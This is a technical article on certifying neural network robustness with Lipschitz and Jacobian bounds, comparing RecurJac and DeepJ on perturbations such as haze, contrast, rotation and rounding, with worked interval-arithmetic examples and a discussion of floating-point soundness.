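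Bounding the margin directly also takes less computation. RecurJac first needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden layer. If CROWN is used to compute them, one more CROWN pass bounds the margin, while RecurJac must still bound the Jacobian, which requires further relaxations. Anyone who runs RecurJac this way can compute both radii and keep the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues mention direct bounds as an alternative but compare RecurJac only with other Lipschitz methods, so their radii don't measure how the two approaches differ on real networks. Direct bounds do better on the small network but may not on every network, because both approaches depend on how well their relaxations fit the network. Training that keeps the Lipschitz constant small can close the gap. Shi and colleagues describe networks trained this way as competitive with those trained on direct output bounds.

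A margin bound compares the output at each point of the ball with a fixed threshold of zero. It does not limit how much the output can differ between two arbitrary points in the ball, and it cannot show that a score rises steadily with one input, as in the income example. Both tasks require bounds on the derivatives.

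## Why does the method not carry over when a function is placed in front of the network?

RecurJac bounds how a network's output changes when someone adds a perturbation to the array entering its first layer. In practice, other computations often come first. Fog may lie between the camera and the object, software may rotate or resize the picture, and most image classifiers normalise the pixel values. In *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) write such a chain as f∘n∘p, where p perturbs or transforms the image, n normalises the result, and f is the network.

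An attacker may alter an image's pixels before software blurs them, in which case the image varies while the function's settings stay fixed. When fog thickens in front of a parked car, the image is fixed and a setting of the function varies. That setting is then the perturbation parameter, and a certificate gives a range of its values within which the network's label stays the same.

RecurJac needs fixed weight matrices and activation functions that act on one number at a time and have derivatives between 0 and some constant. Some chains f∘n∘p already have this form, others can be put in it with some algebra, and a few have no Lipschitz constant.

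### Affine functions merge with the first layer

If μ contains the means that normalisation subtracts and D is the diagonal matrix of the reciprocals of the standard deviations, the first layer's pre-activations are

W₁D(x − μ) + b₁ = (W₁D)x + (b₁ − W₁Dμ).

A program can therefore replace W₁ with W₁D, adjust the biases and run RecurJac on the raw pixels without loosening the bound. This also works for a blur, for resizing by a fixed factor and for rotation by a known angle, because each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of the old pixels.

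Merging can also make the bound tighter. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −1), so its output depends on the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and a blur first replaces both pixels with their average. The merged weights are (0, 0), which gives the correct constant of 0, since the output no longer changes with the input. Bounding the blur and the neuron separately gives an ℓ∞ constant of 1 × 2 = 2.

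All this requires constants that don't depend on the image. Some software divides each image by its own standard deviation, so the divisor changes with the pixels.

Haze is another easy case. With brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), Laurel and colleagues model haze of degree α by turning each pixel x into (1 − α)x + α. For a fixed image this equals x + α(1 − x), a straight line in α. If W₁ and b₁ already include the normalisation, the first layer's pre-activations are

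[W₁(1 − x)]α + (W₁x + b₁),

where 1 stands for an all-white image. This is an ordinary network with a single input, α, and a first weight matrix with a single column. For pixels 0.8 and 0.3, the neuron with weights (1, −1) gets the new weight 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. RecurJac can bound the derivative with respect to α without any change to the algorithm.

If the haze varies and an attacker also alters the pixels, the formula is no longer affine, because it contains αx, the product of two varying quantities.

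### Clipping and denoisers add layers

Image software often clips brightness to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping acts on each pixel separately, and its derivative is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Zhang and colleagues include the hard sigmoid, which has the same shape, among the activations that RecurJac accepts. Clipping can therefore be treated as one more layer, with the identity as its weight matrix.

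A denoiser that is itself a ReLU network also fits the method, because its last affine map merges with the classifier's first. A three-layer denoiser in front of a four-layer classifier therefore makes a six-layer network. Many denoisers estimate the noise and subtract it from the image, so the original pixels have to pass through the hidden layers unchanged. Extra neurons in those layers can carry them, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged.

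The added depth usually loosens the bound, so a denoiser may make a classifier more robust while shrinking the radius that RecurJac can certify.

### Contrast and rotation divide and multiply

Laurel and colleagues change the contrast of an image by replacing each pixel x with

(x − 0.5α)/(1 − α),

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Larger values of α make bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker. At α = 0.5, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 0.9 and a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.1. For a fixed α this is an affine map followed by clipping. When α varies, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and no weight matrix can divide one varying quantity by another.

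To rotate an image, a program works out where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. That point usually falls between four old pixels. Let A and B be the upper two, C and D the lower two, and suppose the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down. Bilinear interpolation then gives the new pixel the value

(1 − a)(1 − b)A + a(1 − b)B + (1 − a)bC + abD.

The formula is affine in the image when the angle is known, because a and b are then constants. If the angle varies, so do a and b, and the formula multiplies them together. Laurel and colleagues say RecurJac cannot analyse such perturbations because it has no rule for multiplying or dividing two varying quantities.

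| Function | Image varies, setting fixed | Setting varies, image fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation by fixed constants | Affine | – |
| Haze | Affine | Affine |
| Contrast | Affine, then clipping | Division, then clipping |
| Rotation with interpolation | Affine | Products, with kinks |
| ReLU denoiser | Extra layers | – |
| Rounding to 256 levels | Jumps | – |

Combining two simple functions can produce a harder one. If we apply contrast of degree α to an image and then haze of degree β, the combined function multiplies 1 − β by a pixel value that depends on α.

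### From thousands of pixels to one parameter

A certificate for added perturbations covers haze if the certified ball contains every hazy version of the image. Haze of degree α changes a black pixel by exactly α, so for a digit on a black background, an ℓ∞ radius of r certifies all haze below r. Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of about 0.023 against one rival class for their ordinarily trained three-layer network. That radius would cover haze of only about 2%, while Laurel and colleagues study haze of up to 63%.

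The ball is a poor fit for haze because it lets every pixel change independently, while haze moves the whole image along one line. It fits rotation even worse. In a 28×28 image, a corner pixel is about 19 pixels from the centre, so one degree of rotation moves it by a third of a pixel, which can change its brightness by a third of the full range if it is next to a sharp edge.

Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction. They say that a single number can represent each perturbation in Laurel and colleagues' work, whereas their own method handles perturbations in many dimensions.

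Having only one input also makes RecurJac's forward version faster. It needs a separate run for every network input, which is slow for images, but one run is enough if the only input is a degree of haze. Laurel and colleagues chose a forward method for the same reason. Their method propagates an interval for each value together with an interval for its derivative.

### Kinks loosen the rules of differentiation

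Clipping has kinks at 0 and 1, and interpolation has them wherever the sampled point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. For example, in a row of pixels with values 0, 1 and 0, the interpolated brightness rises with slope 1 up to the middle pixel and then falls with slope −1.

At a kink the derivative is the Clarke Jacobian, a set of possible slopes. The usual rules of differentiation then give a set that contains the true one but may be larger. The function |x|, whose Clarke derivative at zero is [−1, 1], supplies simple examples:

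- The sum of |x| and −|x| is always 0, so its derivative is 0. Adding the two sets of slopes gives [−2, 2].
- The product (1 + |x|)(1 − |x|) equals 1 − x², which has derivative 0 at zero. The product rule again gives [−2, 2].
- For the pair of outputs (|x|, |x|), the two slopes are always equal. Stacking the sets allows any two slopes between −1 and 1.

The last example matters most for images, because p has thousands of outputs that all depend on the same parameter.

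Laurel and colleagues prove that the containment holds for sums, products, quotients and stacked outputs. This is enough for a sound bound, so these kinks can shrink a certificate but can't make it false. RecurJac already treats ReLU this way.

Treating several inputs one at a time is less safe. In the appendix to *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, Laurel and colleagues warn that the Clarke derivatives for each input separately need not contain the full Clarke Jacobian when placed side by side. An example is

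max(min(x₁, −x₂), x₂ − x₁)

at the origin. Moving x₁ alone gives slopes between −1 and 0. But at nearby points such as (−0.1, −0.3) the function equals x₁, so its slope in x₁ is 1, and the full Clarke Jacobian at the origin includes that slope. Laurel and colleagues avoid the problem by building every function from operations for which the containment does hold.

### Jumps leave no Lipschitz constant

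Cameras and image files store brightness in a fixed number of levels, usually 256. Rounding to these levels is constant almost everywhere and jumps halfway between adjacent levels. Two pixel values only 0.000002 apart can lie on either side of a jump and end up 1/255 apart after rounding, a ratio of about 2,000. The ratio grows without limit as the original values get closer together across the jump, so rounding has no Lipschitz constant.

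The derivative of rounding is zero between the jumps, so a program that simply multiplied derivatives would miss the jumps, compute a constant of zero for the whole chain, and wrongly certify any radius.

Rounding can be handled without differentiating it. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a step, or about 0.002. Suppose the network f has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 at an image x. If an attacker changes each pixel by less than 0.018 and the software then rounds the image, the result is still within 0.02 of x, and f returns the same label. This works because the jumps are small, whereas under a rotation that copies the nearest old pixel instead of interpolating, a pixel can jump from black to white at an arbitrarily small change of angle.

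A continuous function can also lack a Lipschitz constant. Gamma correction, for example, adjusts brightness by raising it to a power. If the power is 1/2, the function is the square root of x, which becomes infinitely steep at x = 0, so no constant is valid near a black pixel.

Laurel and colleagues exclude jumps by requiring that wherever a program branches from one formula to another, the two formulas give the same value at the switch. ReLU meets this condition because its formulas, x and 0, agree at x = 0, but a function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise does not. Laurel and colleagues also show that no algorithm can check the condition for every program, so programmers must either verify it themselves or rely on a partial check.

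### Multiplying the constants of the two parts

One fix is to bound the Lipschitz constants of p and f separately and multiply the bounds, just as the norms of single layers are multiplied to bound a whole network. The resulting bound is always sound but can be too loose to be useful.

Suppose p turns one number into two equal pixels, p(α) = (α, α), and f subtracts them, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂. In the ℓ∞ norm, p has Lipschitz constant 1 and f has Lipschitz constant 2, since raising one pixel by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the output by 2. Multiplying these constants gives a bound of 2 for f(p(α)), but f(p(α)) is always 0, so its true constant is 0. The bound is loose because the constant of f describes the worst direction in pixel space, and changing α never moves the pixels in that direction.

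The loss can be larger with real images. The ℓ∞ constant of a margin adds up the absolute derivatives for all pixels, so it allows for the most damaging mix of brightened and darkened pixels, even though haze never darkens a pixel.

The product also loses locality if the constant for f is global. Laurel and colleagues use such a product as their baseline, multiplying three numbers:

- a local constant for p, because contrast becomes infinitely sensitive as α approaches 1
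- the reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation for n, about 5.0 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for MNIST
- the product of the layer norms for f, which is valid for every possible image.

A better version would use RecurJac or the method of Shi and colleagues to bound f only on a box that contains all the perturbed images. It would be sound and would make the bound local again, but it would still give 2 in the example, where f has the same slope everywhere.

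### Continuing the recursion through the parameter

RecurJac's rules suggest a better way to include p when only one parameter varies. The method below is derived from those rules and has not been published or tested.

Let m be a margin of the network with normalisation merged into its first layer, and let yᵣ be the derivative of m with respect to pixel r. By the chain rule, the derivative of m(p(α)) with respect to α is

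y₁p₁′(α) + y₂p₂′(α) + …,

where pᵣ(α) is the value of pixel r after the perturbation. RecurJac handles sums of this kind at every layer. Suppose interval arithmetic, or a formula for p, has given a range for each pixel pᵣ and a range [aᵣ, bᵣ] for each derivative pᵣ′. The steps are then:

1. Form the box of all pixel ranges, which contains every perturbed image, and run RecurJac on it to get a range for each yᵣ.
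2. For the upper limit, replace pᵣ′ with bᵣ if yᵣ is certainly positive and with aᵣ if yᵣ is certainly negative. For the lower limit, do the opposite.
3. Collect the chosen numbers in a fixed column c. Since Y₁c = Y₂Σ₁(W₁c), the single column W₁c now takes the place of the first weight matrix, and the recursion continues up to the output as before.
4. Where yᵣ could have either sign, multiply its range by [aᵣ, bᵣ] and add the result. This step has to compare all four endpoint products, because pᵣ′ can be negative.

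Zhang and colleagues already merge a fixed column into W₁ when they tighten the ℓ∞ norm, so step 3 needs no new machinery.

The two-pixel network from the earlier explanation of that ℓ∞ step illustrates the benefit of merging. It has two hidden neurons, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 2), and its output is their sum. The first neuron's switch s is uncertain and the second neuron is always on, so y₁ = 1 + s and y₂ = 2 − s. Let the pixels be 0.6 and 0.7, and let the contrast parameter α range from 0 to 0.5. Neither pixel reaches the clipping limits, and the derivative of the contrast formula is (x − 0.5)/(1 − α)², so p₁′ is in [0.1, 0.4] and p₂′ is in [0.2, 0.8].

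With y₁ and y₂ both in [1, 2], plain intervals bound the derivative of the output to [0.3, 2.4]. Merged columns narrow this to [0.4, 2]. For the upper limit, the merged column is W₁(0.4, 0.8)ᵀ = (−0.4, 2)ᵀ, and the largest value of −0.4s + 2 is 2. For the lower limit, the merged column is W₁(0.1, 0.2)ᵀ = (−0.1, 0.5)ᵀ, and the smallest value of −0.1s + 0.5 is 0.4. With a bias of 0.15 on the first neuron, that neuron switches off partway through the range of α, and the derivative reaches both 0.4 and 2.

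The extension is still loose in general, because it bounds each pᵣ′ separately although all pixels share the same α. If the pixels are instead 0.7 and 0.3, the first neuron is always on, so the network itself contributes no uncertainty and the derivative is 2p₁′ + p₂′. The two pixels are equally far from mid-grey on opposite sides, so p₂′ = −p₁′ and the true range of the derivative is [0.2, 0.8]. The extension lets p₁′ and p₂′ vary independently over [0.2, 0.8] and [−0.8, −0.2], so it returns [−0.4, 1.4]. Reaching the upper limit would require α to be 0.5 for one pixel and 0 for the other.

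Splitting the range of α reduces this loss, and two halves already narrow the result to about [−0.09, 1.24]. Splitting the range of a single parameter into 100 pieces requires only 100 runs, but splitting the ranges of 784 pixels is infeasible.

### What the theory forbids and what the algorithm omits

Contrast doesn't actually need the extension. A little algebra turns its formula into

(x − 0.5α)/(1 − α) = 0.5 + (x − 0.5)κ,  with κ = 1/(1 − α).

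The only division left is in κ, which is an increasing function of α alone. Its slope is bounded as long as α stays away from 1, so κ can serve as the activation of a single neuron whose input is α. The next layer has weights x − 0.5, biases 0.5 and clipping as its activation. This gives the chain the form that RecurJac requires, at least over the range of α in question. For the pixels 0.7 and 0.3, the new weights are 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying them by the network's slopes of 2 and 1 and adding the results gives exactly 0.2. The slope of κ is between 1 and 4, so the bound is [0.2, 0.8], which is the true range.

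A product of two varying quantities can also take this form, since

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

The square function decreases for negative inputs, so RecurJac can't handle it directly. But it can be rewritten as z² = σ(z)² + σ(−z)², where σ is ReLU, and the function σ(z)² never decreases. This rewriting creates another dependency problem. If a and b both lie in [0, 1], the derivative of ab with respect to a is b, so it also lies in [0, 1]. When the product is rewritten using squares, RecurJac gives the range [−0.5, 1.5] instead. Rotation would need rewritings like this for every pixel, and for sine and cosine as well, so the bound would probably be very loose.

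Laurel and colleagues state that RecurJac cannot handle the functions f∘n∘p in their experiments. For rotation and for contrast in its usual form, this fairly describes the algorithm as Zhang and colleagues published it. The claim is too strong for haze, because hazing a fixed image only changes the first layer's weights and biases. Laurel and colleagues are also inconsistent about haze. They say existing techniques cannot analyze any of the three perturbations, but their more detailed list of what earlier methods cannot handle includes contrast, rotation and combinations of perturbations, but not haze on its own.

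The theory covers every function considered here except those without a Lipschitz constant on the region, such as rounding. The algorithm, however, does not handle products or quotients, and adding them makes the bounds looser.

The two papers also appear to disagree about convolutions. Laurel and colleagues write that RecurJac is tailored to fully connected networks and cannot immediately analyse convolutional ones, while Zhang and colleagues say that their framework covers them. Zhang and colleagues are right mathematically, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication, but the size of the matrix is a practical problem. A convolution with 3×3 filters that turns a 32×32 colour image into 32 channels of the same size has 864 weights, but the equivalent matrix has about 100 million entries. When Shi and colleagues converted convolutional networks to matrix form, the original program could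 handle one for MNIST but not the larger ones for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

### Products and quotients inside the network

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain the same operations in their own layers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its attention layers score each pair of tokens by multiplying them together, so both factors in each score vary with the input. The layers then turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and use these weights to average the tokens.

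Brau and colleagues explain that this product makes attention non-Lipschitz over the whole input space. For example, if the input is three tokens with the values 0, k and −k, and every learned weight is 1, the first token has a score of 0 with each of the three, so its output is their average, 0. Raising this token slightly shifts attention weight from −k to k. The output changes at a rate of (2k² + 1)/3, which is 1 for k = 1 and 67 for k = 10. No single constant bounds this rate for every k, but the rate is bounded on a bounded region, so a local Jacobian bound can still exist.

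Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean from the numbers in each token and divides them by their standard deviation. Brau and colleagues note that its gain grows without limit as the variance of a token approaches zero. For instance, the token (1.001, 0.999) becomes (1, −1), while (0.999, 1.001) becomes (−1, 1). Software usually limits the gain by adding a small constant to the variance, but with the common choice of 0.00001 it can still reach about 316. Batch normalisation does not have this problem, because after training it divides by fixed constants.

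Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. One way to get a certificate anyway is to cover only the layers after attention. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs errors in text classifiers by changing the weights of the second-to-last layer, and it certifies an ℓ2 radius for each repaired example. Its Lipschitz constant multiplies the norms of the last two weight matrices, so the radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired layer. The certificate does not bound how far that vector moves when one word of the text changes, because the text passes through all the attention layers first.

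## Can the network and the function in front of it be differentiated together?

DeepJ, a tool by Laurel and colleagues, treats the whole chain f∘n∘p as one program and bounds its derivative with respect to the perturbation parameter. Unlike RecurJac, it has a rule for each arithmetic operation, including products and quotients, so one run can cover the contrast formula, the normalisation and the network. The rules come from automatic differentiation, which machine-learning software uses to compute derivatives of programs.

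### Dual numbers

A dual number has the form a + bε. The real part a is a value, and the dual part b is the derivative of that value with respect to one chosen input. The symbol ε follows the ordinary rules of algebra, except that ε² = 0. Multiplication and division then give

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε,

(a + bε)/(c + dε) = a/c + ((bc − ad)/c²)ε,

whose dual parts are the product and quotient rules of calculus. A smooth function φ, such as tanh, turns a + bε into φ(a) + φ′(a)bε, which is the chain rule.

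We can differentiate a program by running it on dual numbers, giving the chosen input a dual part of 1 and every constant a dual part of 0. For example, we can differentiate the contrast formula (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α) with respect to α at α = 0, for a pixel with x = 0.95. We replace α with 0 + ε, so the numerator is 0.95 − 0.5ε, the denominator is 1 − ε, and their quotient is 0.95 + 0.45ε. At α = 0, the pixel's brightness is therefore 0.95 and increases at a rate of 0.45 per unit of α.

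This way of differentiating is called forward mode because the derivatives pass through the program in the same direction as the values. Backpropagation, which most training software uses, starts at the output and works back to the inputs. The dual part has no truncation error, as *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) notes, whereas the slope between two nearby points only approximates the derivative.

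### Dual intervals

A dual number describes a single value of α, but a certificate has to cover a range. Laurel and colleagues therefore replace both parts with intervals. In a dual interval A + A′ε, the interval A contains every value the quantity can take over the region, and A′ contains every derivative. The rules keep their form:

- **Sum:** (A + B) + (A′ + B′)ε
- **Product:** AB + (AB′ + A′B)ε
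- **Quotient:** A/B + ((A′B − AB′)/B²)ε, provided B does not contain zero
- **Smooth function:** φ(A) + φ′(A)A′ε, where φ(A) and φ′(A) are the ranges of φ and φ′ over A.

Min and max need their own rule because they have kinks. If A lies entirely below B, the minimum is the first argument, so its derivative range is A′. If A lies entirely above B, the range is B′. If A and B overlap, either argument could be the smaller one, so the range is the smallest interval containing both A′ and B′. For max, the first two cases swap. ReLU is max(z, 0), so if z has an uncertain sign and a derivative in [2, 3], the ReLU's derivative is in [0, 3].

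*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work in optimisation, notes that the Clarke derivative is inconvenient for automatic differentiation, partly because a program has to carry sets instead of single vectors. Intervals make this manageable because each takes only two numbers to store.

### A worked example

Laurel and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-pixel image, with pixel values 0.95 and 0.2 and a contrast parameter α that ranges from 0 to 0.1. A small network with two tanh layers and no biases takes the adjusted pixels u₁ and u₂ as input. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = tanh(u₁ + u₂) and h₂ = tanh(u₁ − u₂), and its outputs are y₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂) and y₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂). The example omits normalisation for simplicity.

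The parameter enters as [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε. For the first pixel, the numerator 0.95 − 0.5α becomes [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε and the denominator 1 − α becomes [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The quotient rule gives

[0.90, 1.06] + [0.40, 0.62]ε.

Clipping then takes the minimum of this quantity and 1. Because the quantity's range includes 1, the derivative range becomes the smallest interval containing both [0.40, 0.62] and 0, the derivative of the constant 1. The result is [0.90, 1] + [0, 0.62]ε. The second pixel stays well inside the clipping limits, so its derivative range does not change.

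The first hidden neuron receives the sum of the two pixels, [1.05, 1.22] + [−0.43, 0.37]ε. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², which lies between 0.29 and 0.39 for inputs in this range. Multiplying this range by the sum's derivative range, [−0.43, 0.37], gives [−0.17, 0.14] for the derivative of the neuron's output. The other neurons work the same way.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative with respect to α |
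|---|---|---|
| First pixel, u₁ | [0.90, 1.00] | [0, 0.62] |
| Second pixel, u₂ | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] |
| Hidden neuron h₁ | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] |
| Hidden neuron h₂ | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] |
| Output y₁ | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] |
| Output y₂ | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] |

The derivative ranges of the two outputs form the Jacobian bound, a matrix with two rows and one column. Its largest absolute value, 0.84, is a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, so neither output can change by more than 0.084 as α goes from 0 to 0.1. Multiplying separate Lipschitz constants for the contrast formula and the two layers would give 0.62 × 2 × 2, or about 2.5.

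In this example, the real parts alone prove that the label stays the same, because the range of y₁ lies entirely above the range of y₂.

### Where the example loses precision

The derivative of the contrast formula is easy to work out by hand. By the quotient rule it is

(−0.5(1 − α) + (x − 0.5α))/(1 − α)² = (x − 0.5)/(1 − α)².

The parameter cancels in the numerator, which leaves 0.45 for the first pixel. The denominator lies between 0.81 and 1, so the exact range of the derivative is [0.45, 0.56].

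Dual intervals give [0.40, 0.62] because they don't account for the cancellation in the numerator. Its first term ranges over [−0.5, −0.45] and its second over [0.9, 0.95], so adding the intervals gives [0.40, 0.50] instead of the single value 0.45. This is the dependency problem again, since reaching 0.40 would require α to be 0 in the first term and 0.1 in the second.

The computed range of the pixel's brightness is too wide for the same reason. The true brightness rises from 0.95 and reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, but the computed range extends to 1.06. DeepJ therefore has to allow for clipping throughout the range of α, so it includes zero in the derivative's range.

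These losses and the looseness in the later layers together roughly double the constant. Over the range of α, the exact derivative of y₁ is about 0.10 and that of y₂ lies between −0.43 and −0.38, so the best possible constant is about 0.43. Neither exact derivative comes near zero, but both computed ranges contain it, so DeepJ cannot rule out a stationary point.

Rewriting the contrast formula so that α appears only once, as in the previous section, gives the exact range before clipping, [0.45, 0.56], and lowers the final constant from 0.84 to 0.67. Cutting the range of α in half without rewriting the formula lowers the constant to 0.72. Either change is enough to prove that y₂ falls steadily as α rises.

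Dividing the range of α into smaller pieces helps only up to a point. In the piece that ends at α = 0.1, the first pixel reaches the clipping limit, so its derivative range includes both 0 and 0.56 however short the piece is. DeepJ allows one end of this range in h₁ and the other in h₂, so the constant cannot fall below 0.60.

*Abstract Interpretation of Automatic Differentiation*, a position paper, attributes this kind of imprecision to the nonlinear operations in derivative formulas. It recommends bounding several of them together, as later methods do.

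### What the soundness theorem requires

Laurel and colleagues prove that the computed ranges contain every true derivative. For any function f built from their operations, any box X of inputs and any point x₀ in X,

∂f(x₀) ⊆ J(X),

where ∂f(x₀) is the Clarke Jacobian at x₀ and J(X) is the matrix of computed derivative ranges.

Laurel and colleagues give the full proof in the appendix, taking one operation at a time. For a product f₁f₂, the Clarke Jacobian at x₀ lies within f₁(x₀)∂f₂(x₀) + f₂(x₀)∂f₁(x₀). If the earlier steps were sound, the real parts contain f₁(x₀) and f₂(x₀), and the dual parts contain ∂f₁(x₀) and ∂f₂(x₀). By the inclusion property, interval arithmetic then gives a range that contains the whole expression. The theorem of Jordan and Dimakis then gives a Lipschitz constant, because the largest norm of any matrix in J(X) is at least the largest norm of any true Jacobian.

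Every part of the function has to be Lipschitz on X. Some violations are easy to detect. If the range of a denominator contains zero, or the range of an expression under a square root includes zero or negative numbers, the rules return the set of all real numbers as the bound, which is correct but useless.

Branches are harder to check. The language that DeepJ analyses allows branches of the form "if f₀ > c, use f₁, otherwise use f₂", which cover ReLU, clipping and interpolation. The previous section's rule against jumps requires f₁ and f₂ to agree wherever f₀ = c. Bilinear interpolation meets this condition because, when the sampled point lies on the border between two groups of four pixels, both formulas give the same weighted average of the two pixels on that border.

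Laurel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check this condition for every program. Their proof uses Richardson's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value, whether the formula always equals zero. Two branches agree exactly where f₁ − f₂ is zero, so checking that they agree means deciding whether a formula equals zero. Automated solvers can still settle some cases, and a language can avoid the problem by offering only ready-made functions such as min, max and ReLU.

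For smooth formulas, software can do more of the checking. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) describes a program that produces the derivative of a function of one variable, a machine-checked proof, and a condition on the input under which the derivative is valid. The program computes derivatives rather than bounds on them, so it does not replace DeepJ.

### Uncertain branches and splitting

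If a branch condition can be either true or false within the region, DeepJ evaluates both formulas and takes the hull of the results. If each formula contains another uncertain branch, DeepJ has to evaluate four formulas, and n levels of nesting can require 2ⁿ evaluations. Ordinary forward-mode differentiation typically takes only two to three times as many operations as the original program.

A ReLU need not cause this growth, because its two formulas are zero and a number the program has already computed. Rotation is harder because a wider range of angles lets the sampled point fall into more groups of pixels. Laurel and colleagues observed the growth once the range exceeded ±0.1 radians, or about ±6 degrees.

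DeepJ can narrow the range of an input when a branch tests that input directly. Suppose a function equals x² for positive x and 0 otherwise, and x lies in [−1, 1]. Over the whole range, the derivative of x² lies in [−2, 2], but the program uses x² only for x between 0 and 1, where the derivative lies in [0, 2].

Splitting the parameter's range tightens the bounds and reduces the number of uncertain branches. DeepJ cuts the range into equal pieces, bounds the derivative on each and keeps the largest bound. That bound holds over the whole range because a path between any two values of α crosses the pieces in turn, and on each piece the output changes no faster than that piece's bound. The pieces are independent, so the program can process them in parallel. Splitting can save time when it removes enough uncertain branches. With two parameters, however, cutting each range into k pieces produces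 k² boxes.

### Rounding errors

The soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after most operations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separates the rounding error in the program that computes the certificate from the rounding error in the network when it classifies an image.

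Outward rounding deals with the first source by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval still contains the exact result. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes this technique for another verifier, GPUPoly, which also widens every sum slightly to allow for different orders of addition. The order can change the result because a small number can be rounded away when it is added to a very large one.

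Laurel and colleagues built a version of DeepJ that uses the same widening technique, developed by Antoine Miné. Its Lipschitz constants differed from ordinary DeepJ's by less than one part in ten billion, but it took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long across the combinations of network and perturbation they report. They write that its results can capture all possible outputs under different rounding modes and orders of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that Miné's widening does not guarantee this in general, because an interval computed in one order can miss a result that the hardware produces in another.

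Rounding in the network itself is a separate problem that a more careful calculation of L does not solve. Like rounding pixels to 256 levels, this rounding leaves the network without a Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore concludes that DeepJ's rounding option does not produce a sound certificate for the network as it actually runs.

Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds a separate bound E on the effect of rounding throughout the ball. A prediction is certified at radius r if

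m(x) > Lr + E

for every rival class. Murray uses global constants but notes that a sound local constant could suffice, so one from DeepJ might serve. For a composed network, E would also have to cover rounding in the perturbation and the normalisation.

Omitting the term E makes little practical difference for ordinarily trained networks. Murray searched for inputs that contradict the certificates of a program that assumes exact arithmetic. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found contradictions only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A second search, around test images at the usual radii, found none.

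The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.3% of test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual radius were false. The search refuted 370 certificates for CIFAR-10, or 7.9%.

Including E lowers certified robust accuracy only slightly on most of the networks that Murray tested. The exception is CIFAR-10, where it fell from 36% to 17%. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors with a more precise calculation raised it to 28%.

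### Forward or backward

Like RecurJac's forward version, DeepJ needs one pass per input variable. Haze, contrast and rotation each take a single pass, but a 32×32 colour image takes 3,072 if all its pixel values can vary separately. The passes can run in parallel and share their real parts, but the total work is still far greater than for haze.

One forward pass could cover all the pixels at once if each started with the derivative range [−1, 1]. The bound would be loose because this starting range discards the signs that let derivatives cancel. Even in the small one-input network from the earlier sections, it would give a constant of 6 on the ball [−0.5, 0.5], whereas starting with a derivative of exactly 1 gives the correct constant of 2.

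Forward and backward mode give the same derivative with exact numbers, but they can differ with intervals. On this ball, forward mode, which starts at the input, gave the exact range for the small network with both the original last-layer weights and the altered weights (2, −1), and dual intervals do the same.

Forward mode gives looser bounds when the uncertainty starts in an earlier layer. On the larger ball [−0.5, 1.5], one first-layer ReLU is uncertain, so the derivatives entering the second layer's two ReLUs both have the range [1, 2]. These derivatives are always equal, but dual intervals bound them independently and give [−2, 3] for the altered network. The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues give [−2, 2].

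DeepJ also gets its pre-activation bounds from plain intervals, which miss cancellations that CROWN keeps and so can leave more ReLUs uncertain.

Shi and colleagues distinguish DeepJ's single-number perturbations from their own high-dimensional ones. The amount of computation forward mode requires explains this difference. Laurel and colleagues also use DeepJ to vary two parameters at once, such as contrast and rotation angle, but each new parameter adds a pass and, if the program splits the ranges, multiplies the number of boxes.

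A program can also combine the two directions. The untested extension of RecurJac in the previous section goes forward through p, where there is only one parameter, and backward through the network, where there are thousands of pixels but only one margin.

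## How useful are the bounds obtained for composed networks?

DeepJ's bounds for composed networks are often orders of magnitude smaller than the product of separate Lipschitz constants, but most are still far too large to certify a visible change. For rotation, the constants are usually a million or more, while certifying a five-degree rotation of an image with a margin of 10 requires a constant below about 60. The results for haze are better, and two later methods tighten the bounds further, in some cases by a factor of thousands.

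### DeepJ's experiments

Laurel and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. In each set, one network has seven fully connected layers, with sizes taken from the RecurJac experiments. The medium convolutional network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the large one has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The large CIFAR-10 network has more than 62,000 neurons.

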